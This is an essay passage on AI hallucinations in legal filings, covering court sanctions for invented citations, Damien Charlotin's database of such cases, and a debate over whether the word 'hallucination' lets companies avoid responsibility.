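When a lawyer cites an invented case, courts have held the lawyer responsible for checking it. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for using AI to draft much or all of a brief without verifying it, and for not being forthcoming when the court asked about it. In April, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that lawyers' duties of competence and candour apply "no matter the tools attorneys use" (quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

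Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

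The number of new court cases involving AI hallucinations is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and concludes that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate without the total number of filings that used AI.

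Other mistakes are harder to count because they can look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes produced briefs that conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

A lawyer must check a chatbot's answer, though Moffatt didn't have to, because in each case the duty fell on whoever offered the statement for others to rely on. The lawyer signs the brief and presents it to the court, just as Air Canada presented the chatbot's answers to its customers. The lawyer is also trained to check citations, whereas Moffatt had no reason to suspect that the airline's own website was wrong.

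### Whether the word "hallucination" excuses anyone

Several critics think the word "hallucination" makes it easier to avoid responsibility. Shaw calls its popularity "appalling" because the term treats software like a person and "spins actual errors as somehow being idiosyncratic quirks of the system". The researchers Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility for false output. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie criticised human-like descriptions of AI in a January 2026 opinion piece and later proposed the term "undesirable output" instead.

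People who hold the design view can answer that it gives users a useful warning. Users who think of hallucination as an occasional fault may stop checking once the answers look good, but knowing that true and false answers come from the same process gives them a reason to continue. This argument defends the explanation more than the word "hallucination". Bergstrom and Ogbunu hold the design view but reject the word and blame the makers, so people can accept the view without excusing companies.

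"Undesirable output" usefully directs attention to the people the output affects, but it is much broader than "hallucination", and people may disagree about what is undesirable. The shoe shop might not want its bot to tell customers truthfully that a rival is cheaper, while a customer might be happy with a false 60-day limit if the shop honoured it. "False statement" is clearer for a wrong birthday, and "unsupported statement" is clearer for a claim that isn't in the source.

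Companies can also warn users without using the word "hallucination". The disclaimers in the Walters case told users that ChatGPT sometimes generates inaccurate information, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). That plain wording helped OpenAI win, so switching to a plainer term wouldn't necessarily make companies more accountable.

There is little direct evidence on whether the word "hallucination" changes what people think. The closest is a 2024 survey by Inie, Bender and two colleagues, who showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like terms and some not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms, although the results varied with the type of product. The survey didn't measure blame for a false answer or compare "hallucination" with other words for the same mistake.
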